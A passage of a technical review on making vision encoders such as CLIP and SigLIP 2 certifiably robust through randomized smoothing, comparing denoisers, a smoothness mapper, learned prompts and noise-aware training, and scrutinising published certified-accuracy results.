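A similarity of 0.6 between a noisy feature and its clean version becomes (0.6 + 9)/10 = 0.96. This raises the score from 0.80 to 0.98, although the noise does as much damage as before. The features of different images also move closer together, so the margins between classes shrink.

Xia and colleagues avoid this by comparing the corrected noisy features with the clean feature from the original encoder, which does not change during training. They use the same reference in the score and in the guarantee. In the example, adding 3m now reduces the similarity between the noisy feature and the original clean feature from 0.6 to 0.6/√10 ≈ 0.19. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.59, so the loss penalises the false improvement.

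Even with a fixed reference, the average score is an incomplete measure of quality, because a corrector could score well by outputting the same vector for every image. The best constant vector points in the direction of the average clean feature. Its mean cosine similarity to the clean features equals the length of that average, which is approximately the square root of the mean similarity between pairs of images. Encoders often give even unrelated images fairly similar features. If the mean similarity were 0.5, a constant vector would reach an average cosine similarity of 0.71 and a score of 0.85, which is higher than the score of about 0.81 that a typical image seems to have with uncorrected CLIP at σ = 0.5.

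A trained mapper should do better than a constant vector because even noisy features contain a lot of information about the image. But the training loss can also pull uncertain features towards common ones. Images of rare objects are probably the most vulnerable, since the training data contain few features like theirs. A developer can calculate the best constant vector's score from the clean features alone, and a mapper that barely exceeds it is suspect. A developer can also check whether each corrected feature is closer to the clean feature of its own image than to those of other images.

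### Training the denoiser, then the mapper

Xia and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, they freeze the encoder and train the denoiser as described earlier. They trained the small U-Net using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of eight images and eight passes through the data, with all images resized to 256 × 256 pixels.

In the second stage, the denoiser stays fixed too, and training updates only the mapper. The system makes eight new noisy copies of each image, denoises and encodes them, adds the mapper's residual and computes the three losses. According to the supplement to the first version, this stage also takes eight passes through the data, with 16 images per batch. The optimiser is AdamW, with an initial learning rate of 0.0002 that falls towards zero along a cosine curve.

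Training the denoiser before the mapper matters because the denoiser determines which errors reach the mapper. A mapper trained first would learn to correct the feature errors found in very noisy images, and the denoiser would then remove many of those errors. For the same reason, a developer who replaces or retrains the denoiser should train the mapper again.

Training the second-stage mapper requires only the encoder's output, while the denoiser's cosine loss must be backpropagated through the encoder itself. The mapper could therefore be trained for a commercial service that returns features but keeps its model private. For such a service, the denoiser would have to learn from pixel error alone or through a substitute model, as *Denoised Smoothing* did for inaccessible classifiers.

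The first version trained the mapper on 5,000 unlabelled images from a mixture of domains. Eight passes in batches of 16 give about 2,500 updates. Adam-type optimisers usually change a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update. The learning rate averages about 0.0001 over the cosine curve, so a damping factor that starts at 0.0005 can reach only about 0.25. Larger corrections must come from the step size or the channel scaling. If a trained mapper hardly changes the features, the damping factors may be the cause, and a higher learning rate for them may help.

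The training images, like the denoiser, changed between versions of the paper. For its certification tests, the current version replaced the mixed images with images from 50 ImageNet classes, so the mapper may have learned corrections that suit those classes best. In one version, the supplement gives the denoiser's training objective as mean squared pixel error, but the main text adds the cosine loss. A denoiser trained only on pixel error would probably leave larger feature errors for the mapper to correct, so these choices could change how useful the mapper is.

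The published loss weights are for σ = 0.25, and the training algorithm takes a single noise level. Although the mapper receives σ as an input, training at one level gives it little basis for adjusting to others. If the step size is aσ^k, then a = 0.8 with k = 0.5 and a = 1.6 with k = 1 both give 0.4 at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 they give 0.57 and 0.80. Training only at σ = 0.25 cannot determine which is right. A developer who wants one mapper for several noise levels should draw σ from the whole range during training.

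Xia and colleagues also took the denoiser and mapper they had trained with an ordinary encoder and applied them, without retraining, to FARE and TeCoA, the encoders trained to resist attacks. Under FOA, a strong attack on language models that accept images, LLaVA's classification accuracy rose from 24.8% to 66.2% with FARE and from 29.0% to 58.8% with TeCoA. But when M-Attack targeted OpenFlamingo's captions, accuracy with TeCoA fell from 51% to 48%, a difference of only three captions in a test of 100 images. These comparisons combine the effects of smoothing, the denoiser and the mapper, so they do not show whether the mapper's corrections suit the other encoders. They may not, because the mapper was trained to move features towards the ordinary encoder's clean features, and another encoder may represent the same image differently.

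### What the identity loss protects

The identity loss keeps the mapper from changing clean features when σ = 0, though the architecture may already ensure this, depending on the implementation. At σ = 0, the factor σᵏ is zero, and so is the shift b if the small network that computes it has no constant terms. The residual is then zero whatever the weights are, and the identity loss has no effect. Many software libraries add constant terms by default, in which case b can be nonzero at σ = 0 and the loss is needed to suppress it.

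The model can therefore run without noise almost as if the mapper were absent. If the denoiser also leaves clean images unchanged, base accuracy should hardly change. This helps users who want to switch smoothing off for some tasks, but the model has no guarantee in that mode.

The identity loss promises nothing about smoothed accuracy, because the smoothed model runs the mapper at σ = 0.25 or another positive level. Consider the mapper

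M(z̃, σ) = (σ/0.25) · (w − z̃),

where w is a fixed vector. At σ = 0 the residual is zero, so the identity loss is zero as well. At σ = 0.25, the mapper replaces every feature with w, and all images become indistinguishable. Only the other two losses, which use noisy copies, can prevent this.

Results on ScienceQA, a set of questions about images, fit this distinction. Xia and colleagues report that LLaVA's clean accuracy was 54% both with and without their method. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 44% to 47%, still seven points below the clean result. If "clean" means inputs without noise, as the label suggests, the unchanged 54% mainly shows that the added parts do little harm on such inputs. The test had only 100 questions, so the three-point gain under noise is uncertain.

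A developer who cares most about smoothed accuracy could add a loss at the working noise level. The eight corrected copies already available in training can be averaged and compared with the clean feature, using

1 − cosine similarity(average of the corrected copies, clean feature).

The new term trains clean fidelity directly, whereas the existing cosine term can also improve just because the copies agree more with one another. The existing term should stay alongside it, because widely scattered copies could still have an average that points in the right direction. That average would be short, and the feature cosine bound would be weak. It is unclear whether adding the new term would improve accuracy in practice.

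### Purifying features that an attacker has changed

*CLIPure* (2025) also corrects features instead of images, but does so to counter attacks on the image. It takes CLIP's feature of an image that may have been attacked and changes it over several steps. In one example, an attacker had altered a photograph of a valley so that CLIP classified it as a stupa, a Buddhist monument. After several corrections, CLIP classified the feature as a valley again.

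With the correction, a CLIP model with 149 million parameters went from 68.1% to 68.2% accuracy on clean images and from zero to 63.0% under attack. EVA2-CLIP went from 74.6% to 74.7% on clean images and from zero to 71.7% under attack. The correction did not reduce clean accuracy in these tests, whereas smoothing usually does. The comparison is not entirely fair to smoothing, which has to recover from the large noise it adds to obtain its guarantee. *CLIPure* measured accuracy under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it.

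| | Smoothness mapper | *CLIPure* |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to correct | That of each Gaussian-noised copy | That of the received image |
| Cause of the error | Noise of a known level | An unknown attack |
| Correction | One pass through three blocks | Several successive changes |
| Evidence of robustness | Feature cosine bound after averaging, and attack tests | Attack tests |

A correction that works well on attacked features may do little for features with Gaussian noise. *CLIPure* shows that attacked images have unusually high cosine similarities to the labels the attacker chose. Gaussian noise has no target label, and more often seems to blur the differences between labels.

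In principle, a system could combine the two designs by applying the repeated corrections of *CLIPure* to each noisy copy, rescaling the results and averaging them. The guarantee would still hold, because the proof allows any fixed function of the noisy input that returns a vector of length one. But with eight copies and ten correction steps each, the system would need 80 steps per image. It would also need to be tested on Gaussian noise first, since success against attacks does not establish that correction would bring the features of noisy copies closer to the clean features.

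## Adapting the encoder to noise instead

Denoisers and the smoothness mapper compensate for the encoder's sensitivity to noise. A developer can also change the encoder itself so that noise disturbs it less. Results from Xia and colleagues suggest that this would help even a system that already uses both a denoiser and the mapper, because the encoder's own tolerance of noise still mattered with both in place. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius with both was 0.514 for SigLIP 2, 0.455 for CLIP and 0.363 for EVA-CLIP, the same order as without them.

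### Training on noisy images

The oldest repair, which Cohen and colleagues used, is to add Gaussian noise to the training images without changing their labels. This training worked better than a denoiser in the ImageNet tests of *Denoised Smoothing*.

The same method works for other kinds of input. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) fine-tunes a language model that reads network measurements as text, so a small change in a number can change the tokens the model receives. Each training example appears once clean and twice with noise at σ = 0.25. This training makes the model's answers consistent enough for the smoothed classifier not to abstain, but does not alter which changes the certificate covers.

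Training on noisy images does not necessarily make a model worse on clean ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier on 10,000 noisy images, separately at three noise levels, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But this is base accuracy, and a classifier's features can change substantially even when its predictions do not.

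Such movement of the features is harmless if the developer also retrains the final classification layer. It is a serious problem for a model like LLaVA, whose language model was trained on the features of one particular encoder. If fine-tuning rotates those features, the language model receives inputs it was never trained on. Image features stored in a search index would also no longer match the encoder's output, and would all need recomputing.

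For this reason Xia and colleagues rejected retraining the encoder to raise its Gaussian robustness score, judging it too complex and resource-intensive to fine-tune and re-align a large model. Most of the work comes after training, when the developer has to re-align and retest everything that uses the features. The training steps are a smaller obstacle. Each step has three parts that take roughly equal compute: running the network, calculating how the loss depends on its intermediate values, and calculating how the loss depends on the weights. Training a denoiser through a frozen encoder already requires the first two, so freezing the encoder saves only about a third of the encoder's compute in each step.

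A fixed target could avoid much of that expense. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, f_old, and trains the new one, f_new, to minimise the average of

1 − cosine similarity(f_new(x + ε), f_old(x)).

This method uses the denoiser's cosine loss but trains the encoder's weights. As with the mapper, the target has to stay frozen to prevent collapse.

Low-rank adapters reduce the number of values to train. They keep a weight matrix W fixed and add a product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 16,384 trainable values instead of about a million. Removing the adapter restores the original encoder exactly, so one copy of the encoder can serve some tasks with smoothing and others without.

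### Learning prompts for a frozen medical model

Hospitals often have few labelled images and cannot share them freely, which makes retraining a large medical model impractical. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) adapts such a model by changing the text that describes each class. Like CLIP, the model compares an image's feature with the features of sentences such as "An H&E image patch of tumor" (H&E is a tissue stain) and chooses the class whose sentence is closest. PromptSmooth replaces the words before the class name with a few learned vectors and freezes everything else.

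The few-shot version adds noise at several levels to 16 labelled images per class and adjusts the prompt vectors to reduce the classification error, so one set of prompts serves every σ. The zero-shot version uses no labels and tunes the prompts on the test image. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image, averages the predicted class probabilities and takes one training step to lower the entropy of the average, which makes the prediction more confident. Hussein and colleagues also combine the two versions.

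They tested three medical models on six datasets. The table shows how PLIP, a model trained on tissue images, performed on KatherColon, a nine-class dataset. Each cell gives smoothed accuracy, then certified accuracy at the stated radius.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 56.6%, 38.2% | 28.9%, 20.8% | 11.0%, 11.0% |
| Prompts learned on clean images | 71.6%, 56.0% | 22.0%, 16.4% | 11.0%, 11.0% |
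| Trained denoiser | 55.0%, 39.2% | 45.2%, 31.0% | 26.2%, 14.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 53.0%, 49.0% | 53.0%, 41.0% | 53.0%, 16.0% |
| Few-shot prompts | 81.2%, 67.6% | 75.6%, 52.2% | 50.4%, 17.6% |
| Zero-shot prompts | 57.6%, 49.0% | 30.2%, 29.0% | 30.2%, 27.4% |
| Few-shot and zero-shot | 82.0%, 81.0% | 76.6%, 74.8% | 54.0%, 45.6% |

Each cell uses the best of four noise levels, σ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With 10,000 noisy copies, the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, so the middle column needs σ of at least 0.25 and the last column at least 0.5.

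Few-shot prompts raised smoothed accuracy from 28.9% to 75.6% at radius 0.5. Prompts learned on clean images lowered it, so training with noise was essential. The comparison with the denoisers is less fair, because they apparently used hand-written prompts and so did not benefit from the 144 labelled images. A denoiser combined with learned prompts would have been a stronger competitor. When one reviewer questioned the comparison, Hussein and colleagues replied that the denoisers had used the same medical model. The method also failed on PanNuke, a two-class set of tissue images, where few-shot prompts alone gave 50% accuracy at radii of 0.5 and above, no better than guessing.

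PromptSmooth trained in 40 seconds and certified each image in 1.9 seconds, whereas the denoiser took almost nine hours to train and the diffusion model took 4 minutes 40 seconds to certify each image. Changing the zero-shot version's initial prompt from "An H&E image patch of" to "An H&E noisy image patch of" raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 31% to 35%.

Text prompts, however, move only the references with which the classifier compares the image features, and leave the features themselves unchanged. In the earlier example, noise moved the average feature of a cat from 30° to 56°, past the boundary at 45°. If noisy dogs average 85°, moving the two references from 0° and 90° to 25° and 115° puts the boundary at 70°, and both animals are classified correctly. The cat's feature is still 26° from its clean position, so its clean fidelity and feature cosine bound are unchanged, and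 a language model that reads the image features does not benefit.

The successor, PromptSmooth++, also adapts the image encoder. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, say that text prompts alone performed poorly at high noise. Their few-shot version trains text prompts together with visual prompts, which are learned vectors for the image encoder. Their zero-shot version fits low-rank adapters in the image encoder to noisy copies of each test image. They report significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on several medical models. Adapting the image encoder could improve the features themselves, though the training rewards correct or confident classification rather than closeness to the clean features.

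### Tuning on the image to be certified

Test-time tuning produced the most striking results in the table, raising the certified accuracy of few-shot prompts at radius 1.5 from 17.6% to 45.6%. At σ = 0.5, an image can be certified at this radius only if the model classifies at most three of its 10,000 noisy copies differently from the rest, so tuning had made the model's predictions almost unanimous on most of the images it classified correctly.

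The entropy loss rewards this agreement whether or not the answer is right. On RSNA Pneumonia, a set of chest X-rays in three classes, the zero-shot version's smoothed accuracy and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 were both 33.4%. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would score about this much if the classes were equally common.

Test-time tuning also undermines the certificate. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues turns any classifier that performs well under noise into a certifiably robust one, but only if the same base classifier is used for the clean and the attacked image and receives only a noisy copy of each. With test-time tuning, the attacked image gets its own prompts, so the base classifier changes with the input. Hussein and colleagues use the theorem to justify tuning in their reply to reviewers, but neither the reply nor the paper addresses this problem.

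Suppose that the noisy copies of a tissue image average 52% for "tumour" and 48% for "healthy", and that tuning pushes the leading class close to 100%. If an attacker shifts the average to 48% for "tumour" and 52% for "healthy", tuning then makes "healthy" nearly certain. Both images would receive a large certified radius, although they are close together and have different answers. One small training step may have a weaker effect, but the proof does not limit how large that effect can be.

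*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* fixes its noise settings on the clean image. Fixing the prompts the same way has the drawback described earlier, because a hospital that receives an altered image would tune the prompts on that image instead.

A valid certificate has to count the tuning as part of the noisy computation. If every vote tunes the prompts on 100 new noisy copies and then classifies one more, each vote is a fixed function of 101 noisy images. An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts all of them, which is a perturbation of length √101 · ‖δ‖ in the combined input. The certified radius therefore becomes

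R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√101,

about a tenth of the usual value. The maximum for σ = 0.5 and 10,000 votes drops from 1.6 to 0.16, and the system has to tune the prompts 10,000 times. The penalty is so large because averaging 100 noisy copies almost reveals the image, leaving noise of only σ/10.

Better designs devote less of the noise to adaptation. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of differential privacy to certify models that adapt to a noisy input in several steps. The system adapts by masking parts of the image, and its certificates cover attacks that change each value by no more than a fixed amount. Accuracy on clean inputs rose by 1 to 15 points on benchmarks based on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by up to 1.6 points.

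The simplest safe way to use PromptSmooth is to learn the prompts in advance and freeze them. The few-shot version already does this, so the ordinary certificate applies to it. The prompts could also be learned in advance with the entropy loss, using unlabelled images from outside the test set.

### Teaching noisy and clean images to share a feature

A developer who can train an encoder from the beginning can make tolerance of noise part of what it learns. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train an encoder to give noisy and clean versions of an image similar features. They add the same noise pattern ε to an image x at two neighbouring strengths, giving x + t₁ε and x + t₂ε. The encoder learns to match these two with each other and to distinguish them from other images in the batch. For features u and v of the two versions,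 the loss for image i is

−log [exp(uᵢ · vᵢ/0.2) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ/0.2)],

where the sum runs over all images j in the batch. Because neighbouring strengths form a chain from very strong noise down to none, the encoder gradually connects even very noisy images to clean ones. Matching noisy images directly to clean ones worked less well as the noise got stronger.

The other images in the batch prevent the encoder from collapsing, or returning the same vector for every image. In a batch of 4,096, a collapsed encoder would have a loss of ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3, while one that made matching features identical and non-matching features at right angles would have a loss of about 3.4. Another loss compares differently cropped and recoloured versions of each clean image, which encourages the encoder to represent content. Simply adding noise to an existing contrastive method gave much lower certified accuracy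 on CIFAR-10.

After this pre-training, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate classifier for each σ, using labels and a penalty for disagreement between two noisy copies of each image. The table compares these classifiers with an ordinary classifier that runs after one-step diffusion denoising. It lists the time to certify one ImageNet image and the certified accuracy at each radius.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
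|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| Noise-consistent model, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| Noise-consistent model, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The smaller model was about 39 times as fast as the denoiser and at least as accurate at every radius. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and repeats the process for each noisy copy, took 52 minutes to reach 77.8% accuracy at radius zero.

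The advantage in accuracy depends on which classifier is paired with the denoiser. Lei and colleagues used a classifier as small as their own 90-million-parameter model. The larger noise-consistent model had smoothed accuracies of 77.4%, 68.2% and 57.2% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, about 5, 9 and 3 points below those Carlini and colleagues got with a denoiser and the much larger BEiT classifier. Diffusion denoising with a strong classifier therefore still preserved more clean accuracy, but it took far more computation per image.

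Fine-tuning at the matching noise level mainly improved certified accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the larger model had a smoothed accuracy of 69.2% and a certified accuracy at radius 1 of 43.0% when fine-tuned at 0.25. When fine-tuned at 0.5, its smoothed accuracy was 68.2% and its certified accuracy was 51.2%. A model fine-tuned at a lower noise level is therefore also worth trying when clean accuracy matters most.

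These results are for class labels, not smoothed features. Lei and colleagues tested the features more directly by freezing the pre-trained encoder, training a linear classifier on clean ImageNet images and testing on noisy ones. Accuracy fell from 72.7% without noise to 65.5% at σ = 0.25, 55.6% at 0.5 and 44.9% at 1, so the features of noisy images still drifted from the clean ones. One reason is that training matched versions of an image that shared a noise pattern, whereas smoothing averages over independent patterns.

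Reaching this low compute per image also takes a very large training run of 600,000 steps with batches of 4,096, or about 1,900 passes through ImageNet. This produces a new encoder with its own features, which an existing language model could not use without re-alignment.

### Which repair fits which system

| Repair | Access needed | Data | Compute | Downstream tasks | Original clean features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
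| Pretrained diffusion denoiser | Input and output only | None | No training, slow per image | Any | Kept |
| Small denoiser and smoothness mapper | Gradients through the encoder | Thousands of unlabelled images | Moderate training, fast per image | Any that resemble the training images | Kept |
| Few-shot text prompts | Image features and gradients through the text encoder | About 16 labelled images per class | Under a minute of training | One set of classes | Kept |
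| Visual prompts or adapters, trained in advance | Inside of the image encoder | Few labelled images, or more unlabelled ones | Low to moderate | Usually one | Restored by removing them |
| Noise training towards the original features | All encoder weights | Many varied unlabelled images | High | Several, after testing each | Approximately kept |
| Noise-consistent pre-training | Full control of training | A large image collection, plus labels for fine-tuning | Very high training, fast per image | Each needs a new final layer or re-alignment | Replaced |

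If a language model or several services use the encoder, keeping the original features usually matters most, which favours a denoiser and mapper. A hospital with one fixed classification task can start with few-shot prompts, because they train in less than a minute and do not affect anything else. Full noise training makes most sense for an organisation that is about to train a new encoder anyway, because no other models depend on it yet.

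Developers can also combine the repairs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* keeps the denoiser and trains the classifier to tolerate its errors. A developer could similarly train adapters on denoised images instead of noisy ones, so that the encoder only has to adapt to the damage left after denoising.

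## Checking whether the repair worked

A repair has worked if the smoothed model answers nearly as many clean inputs correctly as the original model did. In the published results for Feature-Space Smoothing, the repaired model still loses a moderate amount of accuracy on broad classes of objects and much more on captions. The results for language models are harder to interpret.

### ImageNet after the repair

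Xia and colleagues added the denoiser and the smoothness mapper to three encoders and tested them on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes at σ = 0.5. A classifier with one trained layer predicted the class. The table gives base accuracy, then certified accuracy at each radius.

| Encoder with both parts | Base | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.9% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
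| SigLIP 2 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 85.6% | 81.3% | 76.7% | 64.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 96.6% | 86.4% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

At radius 0, the three encoders are 9.2, 6.4 and 10.2 points below their base accuracy. The original models made few mistakes, so these gaps mean three to four times as many errors.

Attack tests suggest that a loose proof explains little of the gap. It could explain some, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on smoothed accuracy. Xia and colleagues attacked the smoothed encoders with projected gradient descent, which changes the image step by step to damage its feature while keeping the norm of the total change within a limit. With a limit of 0.5, accuracy was 86.4% for CLIP, 91.8% for SigLIP 2 and 86.6% for EVA-CLIP, almost the same as the certified figures at radius 0. Raising the limit to 16 lowered accuracy by less than four more points, so an attack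 of norm 0.5 can hardly have caused the gap, and most of it must come from the smoothing.

Ordinary randomised smoothing, which takes a vote on the class, gave almost identical results with the same repaired encoders (86.8%, 91.3% and 86.4% at radius 0), so switching from averaging to voting would not have recovered the lost accuracy.

To separate the contributions of the two parts, Xia and colleagues repeated the CLIP test without one or both of them:

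| Added parts | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 37.0% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Mapper | 52.1% | 42.9% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| Denoiser | 70.1% | 61.5% | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| Both | 79.0% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 50.0% |

The denoiser accounts for most of the improvement at this noise level. At radius 0.25, it adds 24.8 points on its own, compared with 6.8 for the mapper alone. Adding the mapper to the denoiser gains another 8.9 points.

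This comparison has no column for radius 0, so it gives only an upper limit on how much clean accuracy the repair recovered. Without the added parts, smoothed accuracy was at least 45.3%, because every image certified at radius 0.25 is also correct at radius 0. If base accuracy was 95.9% here too, smoothing lowered it by at most 50.6 points, and the repair recovered at most 41.4 points, or 82% of the loss.

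### Radii above their ceiling

The certified radii on ImageNet are too large to have come from the encoders' own features. For a cosine classifier, the radius is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)),

where γ is the cosine similarity with the clean feature above which the answer is safe. Since γ cannot be negative, the last term is at least Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. The radius therefore cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(Ŝ), however wide the margins are. Certifying a radius of 1 at σ = 0.5 requires a score Ŝ of at least Φ(2) ≈ 0.977.

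Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the general formula for a smoothed score p that has to stay above a threshold τ:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

They certify a safety filter for images with text and set τ far below one half, so that the filter keeps flagging an input even if only a small share of its noisy copies look unsafe. The low threshold gives larger radii. A cosine classifier can't use a low threshold, because its threshold is (1 + γ)/2.

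The feature-level tests used a threshold of 0.75, which makes an image's feature radius σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − 0.674). At σ = 0.5, the classification radius of the same image can be at most 0.337 larger. Both tests used the same set of images, so the two sets of results should be compatible. For CLIP without the added parts, 35.6% of images had a feature radius above 0.125 and 2.6% had one above 0.25. This limits the share that could be certified for classification:

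| Classification radius | Feature radius needed | Largest possible share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.413 | 2.6% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 0.663 | 2.6% | 6.6% |

The repaired encoders have the same problem. The 57.3% of images certified at radius 1 with EVA-CLIP would each need a feature radius of at least 0.663. Those images alone would contribute 0.38 to the average feature radius, but the reported average over all images was 0.363. For CLIP, the 50% of images certified at radius 1 would each need a feature radius well above the average of 0.455. CLIP's average classification radius of 0.82 also exceeds the maximum of 0.455 + 0.337 ≈ 0.79, assuming both averages cover all images.

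Xia and colleagues attribute the larger classification radii to the classifier's wide margins, but the ceiling already assumes the widest possible margin. A more likely explanation is that they calculated Ŝ from the output of the classifier's trained layer, which turns the encoder's feature into a new vector of length one before comparing it with the prototypes.

A trained layer can discard much of the effect of noise. Suppose a clean feature is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number indicates the class and the second the texture, and noise changes it to (0.8, −0.6). The cosine similarity between the two features is 0.28. If the layer keeps only the first number and rescales the result, both features become (1, 0) and their similarity is 1.

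A certificate calculated this way can be valid, because the proof works for any function that returns a vector of length one. But it applies only to this classifier, not to other uses of CLIP's features. The calculated radius also requires the system to run the trained layer on every noisy copy and then average the outputs, because averaging the features first and running the layer once gives a different model.

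### Captions, narrow margins and sampling error

The retrieval tests on COCO compared the encoders' own features directly with the features of the captions. The table gives the share of images for which the correct caption ranked first or in the top five. The last three columns are certified figures at radius 0.

| Encoder with both parts | Base | σ = 0.125 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
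| CLIP, first | 56.1% | 51.9% | 45.2% | 26.8% |
| CLIP, first five | 67.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 37.5% |
| SigLIP 2, first | 67.7% | 65.4% | 60.1% | 43.9% |
| SigLIP 2, first five | 77.9% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 55.4% |

At σ = 0.5, CLIP's figure for the first caption is less than half its base accuracy. The guarantee is also weaker, with an average certified radius of 0.035, compared with 0.068 at σ = 0.125 and 0.100 at σ = 0.25. σ = 0.5 is therefore a bad choice for this task on both measures.

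It is unclear whether the losses at radius 0 are losses of smoothed accuracy. At σ = 0.125, CLIP's figure drops from 51.9% at radius 0 to 19.6% at radius 0.125, then only to 16.8% at 0.25. The steep first drop could mean that the figure at radius 0 includes every correct answer from the smoothed encoder, certified or not, in which case the loss is real. If it includes only certified answers, smoothed accuracy may be considerably higher, because correct answers are hard to certify when captions have narrow margins.

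In the earlier example, the correct caption led by 0.05 and had a similarity of 0.7 to its competitor, which gave γ ≈ 0.998. Even at radius 0, a certificate for this image needs a score Ŝ above 0.99896, which is almost impossible to prove by sampling. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower limit at 0.981 even if every noisy feature matches the clean one. Reaching 0.99896 would take over three million copies.

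Tighter limits help only slightly. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.9993 can still have a 0.1% chance of equalling 1 in all 10,000 samples, so no valid method can prove a higher score from such a sample. This leaves a maximum radius of 0.12σ for the example image, or 0.015 at σ = 0.125, which is below the smallest positive radius in the published table, 0.125.

A radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.125 requires a much wider margin. With the same sampling limit, γ can be at most 0.77. If a competing caption has a similarity of 0.7, the correct caption would have to lead by 0.49. Such a lead is implausible because CLIP usually gives a photograph and its own caption a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Yet the table lists 16.8% of images as certified at this radius. Xia and colleagues may have treated the estimated score as exact, but a typical caption margin would then require a score indistinguishable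 from 1.

The table also seems to contain errors. CLIP's figure for the first five captions is 63.2% at both σ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, and its figure for the first caption at radius 0.125 is 19.6% at both. At σ = 0.25, this 19.6% is higher than the corresponding 17.3% for the first five. The two cannot both be right, because a caption that is certain to stay first is also certain to stay among the first five.

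Ordinary randomised smoothing already uses confidence limits to account for sampling error. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), a study of classifiers that base their predictions on human-readable concepts, calculates limits for all C classes at once and allows each an error probability of α/(2C). With 50 classes, α = 0.001 and 10,000 unanimous votes, this lowers the maximum radius only from 3.2σ to 3.05σ.

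Xia and colleagues apparently left out such a limit for their own method, which would give it a small advantage over voting. With Hoeffding's limit, an image would need an estimated score of about 0.996, rather than 0.977, for a radius of 1 at σ = 0.5.

### LLaVA's unchanged 92.4%

In LLaVA's image classification results, the repair seems to have restored all the clean accuracy lost to smoothing. Xia and colleagues list the same clean accuracy with and without their method for all three encoders, and they say it preserves clean performance.

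| LLaVA encoder | Clean, without → with | Gaussian noise, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% → 92.4% | 80.4% → 89.8% |
| FARE | 93.4% → 93.4% | 72.8% → 91.8% |
| TeCoA | 88.2% → 88.2% | 59.2% → 86.8% |

The paper does not state whether noise averaging was on when the clean column was measured. If it was, 92.4% is the smoothed accuracy and the repair fully succeeded on this task. Otherwise, the figure shows only that the denoiser and mapper do not reduce accuracy on images without noise.

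The exact match makes the second possibility more likely. On the 500 test images, the ordinary encoder got 462 right, FARE 467 and TeCoA 441. Adding noise at σ = 0.25 usually changes some answers near the decision boundary, even after a good repair. It would be a coincidence if the gains and losses cancelled exactly for all three encoders. Also, in the ImageNet tests, "clean" accuracy appears to mean accuracy without noise.

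However, the added parts lowered accuracy on clean inputs in some other tasks. OpenFlamingo's caption accuracy fell from 81% to 78% with the ordinary encoder, from 75% to 69% with FARE and from 65% to 62% with TeCoA. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images fell from 38% to 33% with TeCoA. Either noise averaging or the denoiser alone could have caused these drops, so they do not show whether the repair worked.

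The attack results narrow the range. With smoothing on, LLaVA with the ordinary encoder was correct on up to 87.2% of the same 500 images while under attack. An attack rarely corrects wrong answers, so its accuracy on clean images with smoothing was probably at least this high. After the repair, smoothing would then lower clean accuracy by between zero and about five points.

The noise column is also ambiguous. If Xia and colleagues gave the smoothed model an already noisy image, the model would have added its own noise, and the encoder would have received a combined noise level of √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35. The 89.8% would then come from a harder test than one with clean images. If they instead used a single noisy copy, the 89.8% is a noisy accuracy.

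*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains agents to find paths when an attacker can alter what they observe. Smoothing the trained policies at σ = 0.10 lowered their success rate on clean inputs to about 65%. The paper therefore recommends using the policies without smoothing. It states that the certificate does not apply to the unsmoothed policies, and it reports the certified radius only as a check on how smoothly they behave.

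### What the attacks tested

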